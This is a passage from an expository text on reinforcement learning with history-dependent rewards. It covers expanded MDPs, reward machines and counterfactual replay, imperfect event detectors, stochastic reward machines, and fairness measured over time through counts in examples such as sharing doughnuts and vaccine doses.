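The environment can reduce the number further. Thiébaux and colleagues apply the same reward formula to a world where both statements start out false. Action a makes each of them true with probability 0.8, independently, while action b can only make Q true. If P becomes true while Q is still false, neither action has any effect from then on. The agent can never earn a reward from that state, so the state's label no longer has to record P. Trying a at the start has a 16% chance of leading there, so the best policy uses b until Q is true and then switches to a.

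### Why the expanded problem has the right solution

The expanded MDP keeps the original probabilities, and each path in the original problem matches exactly one labelled path with the same rewards. A memoryless policy for the expanded MDP therefore corresponds to a history-dependent policy for the original problem with the same expected return. Any history-dependent policy for the original problem can also run in the expanded MDP and earn the same expected return. Because the expanded problem is an ordinary MDP, no history-dependent policy for it can beat the best memoryless one. That memoryless policy therefore gives an optimal policy for the original problem.

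The robot can track the label without a sensor for it, because it starts with a known label, and at each step the old label and the new base state determine the new label. It must observe the base state correctly, since one missed request would leave it with the wrong label.

### What the memory costs

The number of labels depends heavily on the rule. If the reward is for "P exactly n steps ago" (⊖ⁿP), the agent has to know whether P was true at each of the previous n steps, because each of those values will decide a reward at some point. This can require 2ⁿ labels for each base state. If the reward is for "P within the last n steps" (◇ₙP), the agent only needs to know how long ago P was last true, which takes a counter with n + 1 values, one for each of the previous n steps and one for anything earlier. The door's counter has three values because n = 2.

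| n | Labels for "P exactly n steps ago" | Labels for "P within the last n steps" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 |

Thiébaux and colleagues mention a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. If each step lasts a minute, a counter with 481 values is enough to track whether the patient has taken a pill in the last eight hours. A full record of whether the patient took a pill in each of those 480 minutes would have 2⁴⁸⁰ possible values.

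The algorithm does not automatically find the counter. In its simplest version, the labels record whether each subformula (each formula that appears inside a reward formula) is true. The full form of ◇ₙP contains ⊖P, ⊖²P and so on up to ⊖ⁿP, so this version also produces 2ⁿ labels. For Q ∧ ⊖⊖P, it produces 16 expanded states instead of 12.

Bacchus and colleagues offer two ways to remove the excess. One is to build the large MDP and then merge equivalent states, using a variant of a standard method for finite automata. Merging is fairly quick, but the computer still has to build the large MDP first. The other is to admit only formulas that regression shows to be relevant, which for ◇ₙP produces the counter directly. They state that this gives the smallest possible expanded MDP, though Thiébaux and colleagues later reported problems with the claim. Finding the relevant formulas can also take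 exponentially many rounds. Bacchus and colleagues suggest starting with this method and going back to subformulas for any reward formula it handles poorly.

Later planners tried to avoid building the whole expanded MDP. Thiébaux and colleagues use a forward-looking logic and create expanded states only when the search for a policy reaches them. Another approach adds a true-or-false variable for each relevant fact about the past and relies on the solver to ignore those that turn out not to matter. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) found both approaches usually preferable to methods that list every expanded state. It also advises designers to keep their formulas short. The tests used artificial problems, so the ranking might differ on practical ones.

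### The smallest sufficient memory

These methods all start from a formula. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out how little memory suffices when we know only how good each future plan would be after each history. He considers a person who decides how much to consume in each period, and whose patience and attitude to risk may depend on everything that has happened so far. He treats two histories as equivalent, and merges them into one memory state, when they meet three conditions.

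- They end in the same physical state.
- Every plan for the future is exactly as good after one history as after the other.
- If the person consumes the same amount next and the same physical state follows, the two longer histories are equivalent as well.

After the final period, two complete histories are equivalent if they have the same utility. The whole classification then follows by working backwards.

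Haskell's rule can distinguish between two histories even if the person would rank all future plans in the same order after either one. Suppose every plan is worth 1 more after one history than after the other. The rule distinguishes between them because an earlier choice may determine which history occurs, and the person has to take the difference in value into account when making that choice.

The condition on longer histories is also necessary. Suppose that after one history, a fair coin toss tomorrow will make every plan worth either 1 more or 1 less, while after another history the toss changes nothing. To someone who cares only about averages, each plan is worth the same today after either history. But the values will differ after the toss, and someone who had merged the two histories couldn't tell which value was right.

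Applying the rule to the door recovers the counter. With at least two steps left, histories fall into three groups: those with a delivery one step ago, those whose last delivery was two steps ago, and all others. With only one step left, the two groups with a recent delivery merge, because in both, delivering would bring a penalty of 1 and waiting would bring none. The memory needed can therefore shrink towards the end of a task.

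Haskell proves that his memory is minimal. If another memory keeps the physical state, can update itself from one step to the next, and reproduces the same utilities, then each of its reachable states falls entirely within one of his groups. It may make extra distinctions, but it must include all of his. He also proves that the best policy based on his memory is as good as the best policy based on the full history, provided that the available choices depend only on the physical state and the memory. If a past event affects what the person is allowed to do but not what they prefer, the memory has to record that event too.

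The theorem relies on fairly restrictive conditions. The last period is fixed, the set of physical states is finite, and the person's choices do not affect how those states change. Haskell does not try to simplify these physical states. The preferences must be complete, transitive, continuous and consistent over time. More consumption now must be better if the value of the future stays the same, and current consumption must not change how the person ranks risky futures. Haskell also fixes a numerical scale for utility and assumes that every risky future is as good as some available future without risk.

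The coffee robot does not satisfy these conditions, because its actions change its surroundings. The door example does not satisfy them either, because an extra delivery can make the household worse off. The merging rule still makes sense in both cases, but Haskell's proofs do not cover them. The smallest memory can also be large. For "P exactly n steps ago", any two different records of the last n steps eventually lead to different rewards if enough steps remain, so the smallest memory still has 2ⁿ values for each base state.

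### Richer rules and unknown rules

Bacchus and colleagues' logic cannot express some rules that need little memory. Suppose the household changes its rule so that a delivery earns +1 unless another earned +1 in the previous two steps. A robot that delivers at every step would earn +1 at steps 0, 3, 6 and so on. A counter with three values can implement this rule, but the backward-looking logic cannot express counting in threes without limit. It also cannot express "an even number of steps, all with P", an example from Thiébaux and colleagues.

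Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, replaced it with a logic that covers every rule a finite automaton can check, including this one. An automaton reads the history one step at a time and moves between a finite number of states, and its current state serves as the label. Toro Icarte and colleagues' reward machines use a similar structure. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though Brafman and colleagues say it is usually manageable. Each reward formula gets its own automaton, so a designer can add a new rule without rebuilding the others. A finite automaton cannot check rules that require unlimited counting, such as rewarding equal numbers of steps to the left and to the right.

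In all this work the designer writes down the rule. Gaon and Brafman instead let the agent infer an automaton from histories that did and did not earn a reward, and then add the automaton's state to its own. They combined two standard reinforcement learning algorithms with two methods for learning automata, L* and EDSM. With L*, the agent tries to act out the histories that L* selects to find out whether they earn a reward. EDSM builds an automaton from histories the agent has already collected.

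Gaon and Brafman prove that an agent using L* eventually reaches an optimal policy if an automaton can represent the rule, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the underlying learning algorithm finds the optimal policy in an ordinary MDP. The proof puts no limit on how long this takes.

In the simplest tests, the agent chose between several levers and earned a reward only for certain sequences, such as pulling lever 1 four times and then lever 3. A memoryless agent kept pulling the same lever and earned nothing. L* did much better than EDSM here because the agent could easily perform any sequence it needed to check.

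The results were more mixed when a robot had to clean stains and pick fruit on a 5 × 5 grid, where its actions often failed. One rule rewarded the robot, three steps late, for the first fruit it picked after cleaning every stain. With EDSM and Q-learning, the agent found the best policy after about 3 million steps, roughly as fast as an agent given the correct automaton in advance. L* performed poorly. Another rule rewarded picking a fruit immediately after two moves to the right. This time L* found the best policy after about 10 million steps, while EDSM got stuck on a worse one.

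Even these small problems took millions of steps, partly because the agent has to explore whole sequences of actions and tends to repeat any sequence that earns a reward. The method also assumes that rewards contain no randomness. A newer algorithm, QR-Max, needs less experience because it learns the environment and the automaton separately. According to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025), the agent has to try an action many times to estimate its uncertain effects, but one observation is enough to learn each step of the automaton, because the automaton always responds to the same event in the same way.

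## The office robot: a small automaton that tracks progress

A designer can describe the memory directly, as a few stages with arrows between them, instead of writing a formula. Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines for this purpose in 2018 and published a fuller account in 2022. They point out that somebody has to program the reward function, yet learning algorithms usually treat it as a black box, so the agent must discover its contents by trial and error. With a reward machine, the agent can see how the reward is organised and use this to learn faster.

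They tested the idea in Office World, a grid of rooms where a robot moves one cell at a time in four directions. The robot picks up coffee or mail by entering the cell that holds it, and delivers what it is carrying by entering the office cell. Decorations stand in some cells and break if the robot steps on them. Four other cells carry the letters A, B, C and D. There are four tasks, all of which forbid breaking a decoration:

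- deliver coffee to the office
- deliver mail to the office
- deliver both coffee and mail to the office
- patrol A, B, C and D.

The robot's position does not show whether it has picked up coffee, so a reward based on position alone is the same whether the robot delivers coffee or arrives empty-handed.

### Inside the machine

A labelling function L connects the machine to the environment. After each step, it takes the old state s, the action a and the new state s′, and returns L(s, a, s′), the set of named events that occurred, such as "coffee" or "office".

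The machine has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state. It may also have terminal states, which end the task. Two functions determine what it does. If the machine is in state u, then δ gives its next state and ρ gives the reward:

u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), r = ρ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a simple reward machine. In the general version, each machine state has its own reward function of s, a and s′. For example, a designer needs the general version to penalise a robot for the force it uses, because force is a matter of degree rather than a named event.

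The coffee task needs two states besides the terminal one. In u₀ the robot has no coffee yet, and in u₁ it has some. The table shows what happens when the robot enters the office before it finds the coffee.

| Step | Robot enters | Events | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the office | office | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | an empty cell | none | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | the coffee cell | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
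| 4 | an empty cell | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | the office | office | u₁ → end | 1 |

Steps 1 and 5 can be the same move from the same neighbouring cell, but only step 5 earns a reward. If the robot stepped on a decoration at any point, the machine would go straight to a terminal state and give no reward.

The task with both coffee and mail takes four states: neither item, coffee only, mail only, and both. Two routes lead from "neither" to "both", so the robot can collect the items in whichever order is shorter. A patrol in a fixed order also takes four states, one for each letter the robot must visit next, and the last state leads back to the first. Designers who prefer temporal-logic formulas can use them, since software can translate many of them into reward machines.

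### A machine for the door

The household's rule about deliveries needs three states and one event, "delivered". The following machine has states 0, 1 and 2, named after the values of the counter c.

| Machine state | Event | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a delivery is welcome) | delivered | +1 | 2 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (one more wait needed) | delivered | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
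| 2 (two more waits needed) | delivered | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | none | 0 | 1 |

This machine has no terminal state, because the robot's job never ends.

To choose well, the robot has to look at both its own state s and the machine's state u. The pairs (s, u) are the states of an ordinary MDP. When the robot takes action a, the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability p(s′ | s, a), and δ then determines u′. The probability of reaching (s′, u′) is therefore p(s′ | s, a) for that value of u′ and 0 for any other. The reward depends only on u and the current step. Neither calculation uses anything that happened earlier, so the transitions and the reward are both Markov.

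In Office World, a robot next to the office sometimes earns 0 and sometimes 1 for stepping in. Once the state includes u, stepping in always earns 0 from (next to the office, u₀) and 1 from (next to the office, u₁). As with Bacchus and colleagues' expanded MDP, any algorithm for ordinary MDPs can then solve the task, but the state space is larger.

### Replaying one step from every machine state

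Treating the pairs as an ordinary MDP ignores the fact that the agent can see the whole machine. Suppose the robot enters the office without coffee. An ordinary learner learns only that entering the office doesn't get it coffee. But the robot could also work out that the same move would have earned a reward of 1 and finished the task if the machine had been in u₁.

Toro Icarte and colleagues turn this into a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines. After each real step from s to s′, the agent computes the reward and next machine state that would have followed from each machine state ū. It then learns from all these experiences as if they had happened. This is valid because the machine's state doesn't affect how the environment changes, so s′ would have been just as likely whatever ū was.

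With Q-learning, a learning rate of 0.5 and estimates that start at 0, the visit to the office immediately raises the estimated return for entering it with coffee from 0 to 0.5. When the robot later finds the coffee, it already has a positive estimate for taking it to the office. The effect is stronger at the door, where one delivery supplies the three "delivered" rows of the machine's table and one wait supplies the other three, so two real steps cover every combination of state and action.

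The method needs an algorithm that can learn from behaviour other than its own, such as Q-learning. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with replay still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

They also propose two other ways to use the machine. One is a hierarchical method that learns a separate skill, such as "get the coffee", for each arrow, and a higher-level policy that chooses between skills. Each skill is trained to complete its own arrow as fast as possible, so in Office World the robot learns to fetch the nearest coffee even if coffee from another cell would make the whole trip shorter.

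The other way, reward shaping, adds small rewards along the way without changing which policies are optimal. It assigns a number Φ to each machine state and adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward at each step. For the coffee machine with a discount γ of 0.9, the method sets Φ to −0.9 in u₀, −1 in u₁ and 0 at the end. Each uneventful step then earns 0.09 before the robot has coffee and 0.10 afterwards, which makes having coffee slightly more attractive. Breaking a decoration now earns 0.9 or 1.0, because it also leads to a terminal state. A robot that stood still forever would collect the same discounted total, 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9 without coffee or 0.10/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0 with it. Breaking decorations is therefore still no better than doing nothing, and delivering the coffee, which now earns 2, is better than both.

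### Results from 2018 to 2022

In the 2018 experiments, an earlier form of replay, with separate estimates for each machine state, beat both an ordinary learner and a hierarchical one. The agents trained on several tasks at once, so some readers thought the method needed several tasks. The 2022 account added single-task experiments. The ordinary learner in these comparisons could also see the machine's state, so the comparisons measure the benefit of replay but not how much the memory itself contributes.

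In Office World, over 60 runs, the agent with replay quickly learned to do all four tasks optimally, far ahead of ordinary Q-learning. The hierarchical agent improved fastest at first but settled on slightly worse routes. When the agents trained only on the task with both coffee and mail, replay was still ahead, but by less. The gap was much wider in a larger grid modelled on the game Minecraft, where agents had to collect materials and make objects from them, and ordinary Q-learning made almost no progress.

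The clearest numbers come from a simulated running robot with six joints. In one task, it received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points and a small penalty for the force it used. Over 20 runs, agents with replay completed about 9 laps in 1,000 steps by the end of training, and hierarchical agents about 6. The hierarchical agents ran at full speed to each turning point and overshot it, while agents with replay learned to brake beforehand. The ordinary learner did no better than random behaviour, even after 30 million steps and three days of computing.

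The researchers designed another task to be hard for replay. It gave a reward of 1,000 only for reaching a distant point, with several markers on the way. The hierarchical agents did best, arriving in under 90 steps. Agents with replay took about 120 steps to get there in some runs but were unreliable. Replay can produce a reward only if some machine state would have rewarded a step the robot actually took, and a robot that never gets near the end takes no such step.

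Replay also takes more computing time, because the agent makes one update per machine state. Training on all four Office World tasks took 32 seconds with replay and 3 seconds without. In a harder environment with moving balls, where agents learned ten tasks together, training took about 23 hours with replay and 3 hours without. Reward shaping helped both ordinary learning and replay on the grids, but not in the environments with continuous positions and speeds.

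### When the detector misses a delivery

A reward machine can recognise exactly the regular patterns, which combine sequences, alternatives and repetition. Like any finite automaton, it cannot count without bound.

A machine also depends on its labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the event detectors work perfectly, but acknowledge that this is unrealistic for many real problems. Suppose a camera at the door reports deliveries but misses the first one. The robot has learned to deliver in state 0 and wait otherwise.

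| Step | Action | Label | Machine state | Machine's reward | Household's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | deliver | none (missed) | 0 → 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | deliver | delivered | 0 → 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | wait | none | 2 → 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wait | none | 1 → 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | deliver | delivered | 0 → 2 | +1 | +1 |

The machine is still in state 0 after the missed delivery, so the robot knocks again straight away, and the machine rewards it for doing so. By step 4 the error no longer has any effect, because this machine's state depends only on the last two steps.

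If the camera misses each delivery independently with probability m, the robot repeats a cycle. It delivers until the camera registers a delivery, which takes n = 1/(1 − m) attempts on average, and then waits twice. The household welcomes the first delivery in each cycle and dislikes the others, so it gets 1 − (n − 1) = 2 − n per cycle of n + 2 steps. Its average reward per step is

(2 − n)/(n + 2) = (1 − 2m)/(3 − 2m).

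The machine gives a reward of 1 per cycle, for an average of (1 − m)/(3 − 2m). With a perfect camera, both averages are 0.333. If the camera misses one delivery in ten, the machine's average falls to 0.321, while the household's falls to 0.286. A designer who monitors only the machine's reward sees a loss of 4%, when the true loss is 14%. At m = 0.5, the household would do as well with a robot that never delivered anything. More training would not help, because delivering in state 0 and waiting otherwise still maximizes the machine's reward.

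Missed detections are worse when they occur together. If the camera fails in the dark, a robot that learned its policy by day will stay in state 0 all night and knock at every step. The designer could take the label from the robot's own action rather than the camera, but the machine would then not register a delivery by another robot. False alarms also matter, because a single false report of a broken decoration permanently ends the coffee task.

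### Foundation models that write machines and detect events

Someone with expertise also has to write the machine and its detectors anew for each environment. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that can process text and images, to write both. Given a description of the task and a picture of the environment, the model produces the machine, the Python code that detects events, and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". Another model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person can correct it.

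The agent receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction instead of a state number. Instructions with similar meanings have similar encodings, so what the agent learns about fetching a blue key can also help it fetch a red one. The agent's total reward is the environment's own reward plus any reward the machine gives for progress.

The researchers used GPT-4o to generate the machines for every environment but one, where they used various open-source models, and they averaged the results over three runs. On three long puzzles with keys, doors and obstacles, their agent got a nearly perfect score. The same learning algorithm made no progress without a machine, even with a bonus for exploring, and neither did a language model that chose the actions itself. In a 3D world similar to Minecraft, the agent consistently gathered wood, stone and iron and then mined a diamond, while an agent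 rewarded only for the diamond made very little progress. On most of the robot-arm tasks, the agent with a machine succeeded more often than one with only the sparse reward.

None of these baselines received intermediate rewards from a machine, so the results show the value of those rewards at least as much as the value of memory. A further experiment, which trained one agent on up to ten tasks at once, partly separates the two. An agent given only the machine's rewards learned but struggled, because it had no information about which stage it was in, and an agent given only the instructions learned little. Only the agent given both kept up its performance across ten tasks. It could also complete a new task made up of familiar stages without further training.

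In a simulator, code works well as the detector because it can look up the position of every object. A robot with a camera cannot do this, so *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses a vision-language model to label each image by answering questions such as whether the drawer is open or whether the robot is on a red object. The reward machine keeps track of progress through the whole task, so the model does not have to judge it.

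Since these answers are sometimes wrong, the method replaces the single machine state with a belief, which gives a probability b(u) for each machine state u. After each new set of labels, the updated probability of state u′ is proportional to

Σ b(u) × P(L | u) × P(labels | L),

where the sum covers every earlier state u and every set of true events L that would move the machine from u to u′. P(L | u) is how likely those events are in the first place, and P(labels | L) is how likely the detector is to produce these labels when they occur.

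Parac and Ardon illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a red object on an 8 × 8 grid containing six objects, each with a colour and a shape. Suppose the detector recognises each property 90% of the time when it is present and reports it 5% of the time when it is absent. If it reports "red" but no shape, a machine that treated the label as correct would mark the task complete. The belief update instead weighs the possible explanations. A false alarm, almost always on an empty cell, has a weight of about 0.037, while a red object whose shape was missed has a weight of only 0.0024. The belief that the robot has not yet reached a red object therefore stays at 94%. If the detector reports both "red" and "circle", the belief that it has reached one rises to 84%. The agent's reward at each step is the change in its expected total reward so far.

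The researchers trained agents on recorded data from this grid, a simulated robot arm, and a 3D room. They compared these agents with one that imitated the recordings and two that used a vision-language model to score the whole task. The table gives success rates over five runs for some of the tasks. The last column shows the same method with perfect labels.

| Task | Best baseline | RM-VLM | Perfect labels |
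|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: visit all six objects, red before blue before green | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Arm: open the drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Arm: close and lock both | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Arm: put the cube in the drawer | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 3D room: pick up red, green and blue boxes in order | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
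| 3D room: pick up three balls in order and never a box | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Poor labels account for the weak result on closing and locking. The model was right only 59% of the time about whether the window was fully open, and 75% of the time about the drawer. But a different learning algorithm reached 0.92 on this task with the same labels, so the effect of poor labels also depends on how the agent learns. On the 3D tasks, perfect labels made almost no difference, so the remaining failures there have some other cause.

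To test the effect of label errors, Parac and Ardon took perfect labels for the grid and flipped some of them at random. The recorded episodes last about 47 steps, with five labels per step, so flipping 2% means nearly five wrong labels in a typical episode. On the task with all six objects, a machine run directly on these labels was in the wrong state at some point in 46% of episodes, and its success rate fell to 55%. The agent with a belief still succeeded 79% of the time. With 5% of labels flipped, the success rates were 16% and 52%.

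Computing the belief requires an estimate of how often the detector errs, made from recordings with correct labels. When the detector's error rate was 5%, an agent that assumed 10% learned nothing, but assuming 2.5% did no harm. Computing the belief also requires knowing which events can occur together. An earlier version without this information failed completely on the six-object task once 2% of labels were wrong.

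These agents trained with machines written by experts, so the success rates do not measure the whole process from language to behaviour. In a separate test of the writing step, a language model produced the event names and an equivalent machine in 114 of 120 attempts, and the other six machines were malformed. The model worked best when it wrote a small machine for each independent part of a task and a program then combined them. When the researchers asked for one complete machine, it failed in all ten attempts on each of three robot-arm tasks, where the order of the steps was only partly fixed. On this evidence, writing the machine is now easier than detecting the events, at least for short tasks like these.

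### Conditions on the raw state

If the environment's state already consists of meaningful numbers, the designer may not need a separate detector. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) label each arrow with a condition on those numbers, such as 2 ≤ x < 3. The machine follows the arrow whose condition the new state satisfies. The method needs only the environment's usual state and reward, so it works with standard software that produces no event labels.

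Krug and Neider tested symbolic machines in a version of Office World with 15 × 11 positions. In one task, the robot earned rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for reaching three places in order. Ordinary Q-learning performed poorly because it had no memory. A neural network that received the last 100 states also performed poorly, although Krug and Neider considered 100 states enough to cover the task. Symbolic machines reached the best possible score, exactly matching ordinary reward machines with hand-written labels. This match is expected because the two methods make the same updates when the conditions and labels agree.

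Both kinds of machine did well but fell short of the optimum with continuous positions and in a task where a car had to climb two hills in order. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the neural networks that estimate returns, which are not guaranteed to find the best policy. In other tests, the agent inferred the machine from experience. It found an equivalent machine on the discrete grid, but on the continuous version, the machine it inferred was slightly wrong when it also had to work out the conditions.

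The method avoids labels only when a simple condition can describe the event. Each state in the test environments consists of at most a few numbers, such as position and speed. A range of pixel values would hardly define "coffee delivered" in a camera image, so a robot that sees only images would still need a detector. The conditions also apply only to the state that the robot enters. The state at the door is the same whether the robot has just delivered coffee or just waited, so the designer would have to add the robot's last action to the state before a symbolic machine could apply the household's rule.

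### Rewards that vary by chance

The same history may earn different rewards at different times, even with perfect labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025, extending a 2022 conference paper) describes a miner who fetches equipment, digs up gold or platinum and sells it at a market where prices fluctuate. In a stochastic reward machine, each arrow has a probability distribution from which the agent's reward is drawn.

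This noise is a minor problem if the designer supplies the machine, because Q-learning averages over random rewards and two machines with the same average rewards lead to the same best policy. It matters more when the agent has to infer the machine. If a platinum sale gives a reward of 0.95 one day and 1.05 the next after identical events, no ordinary reward machine fits both. If no two histories match exactly, an ordinary method may find a machine that fits, but only by adding states to explain random differences.

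Corazza and colleagues give the agent a limit ε on the noise and accept any machine whose average reward is within ε of every reward the agent has observed. When a new observation breaks this rule, the agent first tries to adjust the averages and adds or rearranges states only if that fails. In ten runs of the mining task, this method reached the best policy sooner than a method that replayed each surprising sequence 20 times and averaged the results. An ordinary inference method kept building larger machines until it ran out of time.

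In a farming task, the agent had to plant, water, harvest and sell, while the condition of the field changed at random. The averaging method got stuck because it needed the agent to see the same sequence five times, which rarely happened. The new method still learned the best policy. Without noise, all three methods did equally well on both tasks.

The designer has to know ε in advance, and it must be small enough to distinguish different rewards. For example, if one outcome's reward ranges from 0.1 to 0.2 and another's from 0 to 1, then ε is 0.5, and the method may treat the two as the same even though their averages are 0.15 and 0.5. The method also assumes that every label is correct, so a camera that missed a delivery would cause errors, as it did for the door robot.

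## Sharing out doughnuts: counting who has been served

Suppose a distributor has 80,000 doses of vaccine for two countries, A and B. One plan ships 20,000 doses to A in January and again in February, then 20,000 to B in March and again in April. Another plan ships 10,000 doses to each country every month. Under both plans, each country has received 40,000 doses by the end of April. The plan with larger shipments is cheaper, but it leaves B without vaccine until March.

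*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2024) uses these plans to argue that the fairness of a decision often depends on earlier decisions. Sending A another 20,000 doses is fair if B is 20,000 ahead, but the same shipment is unfair if A is 20,000 ahead. The paper points out that COVAX, the vaccine-sharing programme of the COVID-19 pandemic, wanted participating countries to progress at the same rate, and that its allocation algorithm took past deliveries as an input.

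### Fairness at the end and along the way

To measure fairness, Alamdari and colleagues first turn the history into one number per person or country, such as the number of doses received so far, and then combine these numbers into a score. The designer also has to choose when to check the score.

- Long-term fairness depends only on the numbers at the end.
- Periodic fairness combines checks at regular intervals, such as every month.
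- Anytime fairness checks after every step.
- Bounded fairness checks whenever the history meets some condition, for example after each million doses.

Suppose the score at each check is minus the gap between the two countries, and the designer adds up the scores. With a single check at the end, both vaccine plans score 0. With monthly checks, the plan with large shipments has gaps of 20,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 0, so its total score is −80,000, while the other plan still scores 0.

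A drawback of adding up scores is that if A is ahead one month and B the next, the sum counts two unfair months, though some people would say they cancel out. A score of −20,000 does not show which country was ahead, so Alamdari and colleagues also allow measures that use each country's numbers from every check. Periodic checks also require extra memory because the agent has to know how far away the next check is, but a counter that restarts after each check is enough.

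### Three children and 24 doughnuts

In the main example, three children share 24 doughnuts, and a server hands out one at each step. The doughnuts disappear almost immediately, so the current state doesn't show who has already had one. There are 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, possible sequences of recipients for the 24 doughnuts.

Checking whether the outcome is fair only requires counting how many doughnuts each child has had. Only 2,925 combinations of three counts add up to 24 or less. About 9.5 billion serving orders end with eight doughnuts each, and they all produce the same final counts. If the state includes the counts, any reward that depends only on them is Markov.

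The memory can be smaller if the designer only wants to know whether every child ends with eight doughnuts. All histories in which some child has had nine can then share one memory value, because that child can no longer end with eight. The other histories need 9³ = 729 values, for a total of 730.

Acting fairly takes even less memory. A server who always serves A, then B, then C has to remember only whose turn is next, which has three possible values. Each person gets eight doughnuts, even though the server never knows the counts.

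| Purpose of the memory | Values needed |
|---|---|
| Recall any complete order of service | about 282 billion |
| Recall the three counts at any point | 2,925 |
| Tell whether each child ends with eight | 730 |
| Serve the children in turn | 3 |

The difference arises because a reward function has to score every history the agent might produce, including the unfair ones it tries while learning. A server who follows a fixed rotation produces only a few of these histories. The rotation also assumes that every child is present for their turn and that nobody else hands out doughnuts. If children come and go, the server could keep a queue, serve the first child in it who is present, and move that child to the back. With three children, the queue has only six possible orders. But a child who missed three turns would get one doughnut on returning, and the queue, unlike the counts, would not record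 that they were still two behind.

A server with no memory does much worse. If it picks a child at random each time, the first three doughnuts go to three different children only 2/9 of the time. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example with n people in which a policy that ignores past rewards achieves an expected score of at most 1/n, while one that keeps track of them achieves 1.

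Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough if and only if finite automata can compute everybody's numbers from the history. Turn-taking meets this condition, but keeping counts does not if the doughnuts never run out, because a finite automaton cannot count without bound.

Even a strict rotation can look unfair by some measures. A preliminary version of *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Creager and colleagues, 2023) suggests measuring the share of time each person is in first place, counting ties, and using the lowest share as the score. Under the order A, B, C, child A is always in first place, while C is in first place only after every third doughnut, so the score is 1/3. If the server reverses the order every other round (A, B, C, C, B, A), each child is in first place two-thirds of the time, but the server has to remember its position in a cycle of six.

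### Scoring the counts

For their experiments, Alamdari and colleagues score the counts with the formula

W = Σ log(countᵢ + 1),

where the sum covers every person i. This is the logarithm of a product, so it is a version of Nash welfare, which multiplies everybody's utilities together. Adding 1 to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero when somebody has had nothing. With natural logarithms, 24 doughnuts can score as follows.

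| Split | Score W |
|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 6.59 |
| 10, 8, 6 | 6.54 |
| 12, 12, 0 | 5.13 |
| 24, 0, 0 | 3.22 |

The formula scores even splits higher because each extra doughnut given to the same child adds less than the one before. A child's first doughnut adds 0.69 to the score, while the ninth adds 0.11. The value of serving a child therefore depends on how many doughnuts that child has already had.

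The same formula can also distinguish between orders of service that end with equal counts. For example, it can distinguish a server who rotates between the children from one who gives eight doughnuts in a row to A, then eight to B, then eight to C.

| When the score counts | Rotation | Eight in a row |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 6.59 | 6.59 |
| After each dozen, added up | 11.42 | 10.40 |
| After every doughnut, added up | 108.6 | 91.1 |

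Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, apply the same framework to groups whose members want different things. In their example, an AI assistant books dinners for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has been to their favourite type of restaurant. The final score adds 1 to each count and multiplies the results, treating each friend as a new person at each check. Without the added 1, the score would be zero if even one friend missed out in the first ten dinners, however good the later dinners were. Klassen and colleagues leave open which measures suit people's preferences best, and suggest looking at how people already use turn-taking and queues.

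### Learning from invented counts

Putting the counts in the state gives the agent many more situations to learn about. FairQCM, an extension of Q-learning by Alamdari and colleagues, speeds up learning by replaying each real step as if the counts had been different. This is similar to the replay method for reward machines, which varies the machine state instead of the counts.

Suppose three children have had 2, 0 and 1 doughnuts, and the server gives the next one to the second child.

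| Experience | Counts before | Counts after | Reward W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 2.48 |
| Invented | 3, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 2 | 3.87 |
| Invented | 4, 1, 3 | 4, 2, 3 | 4.09 |

Counts have no upper limit, so FairQCM can replay each step from only a few of them. In the doughnut experiments, it raised each person's count by one or two, which gives 2³ = 8 invented experiences per step for three people and 2⁵ = 32 for five. Raising the counts lets the agent practise for situations it may reach later in the episode.

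The agent must choose the invented counts before it sees the outcome of its action. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of an agent that invents extra experiences only after winning a lottery, and so overestimates its chance of winning. They prove that, with this precaution, FairQCM converges when it keeps a separate estimate for every combination of state, counts and action.

### The doughnut shop and the bank

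Alamdari and colleagues ran their main experiment in a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. The shop has five customers, each at the counter with probability 0.8 at any step. The server sees who is there and chooses one of the five to serve. The reward is the current value of W, or 0 if the chosen customer is absent and the doughnut goes to waste. W would be 15.2 if every customer had 20 doughnuts, so wasting a doughnut forfeits much more reward late in the episode than at the start.

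They compared agents with different memories. All the learning agents used deep Q-networks, which estimate returns with a neural network.
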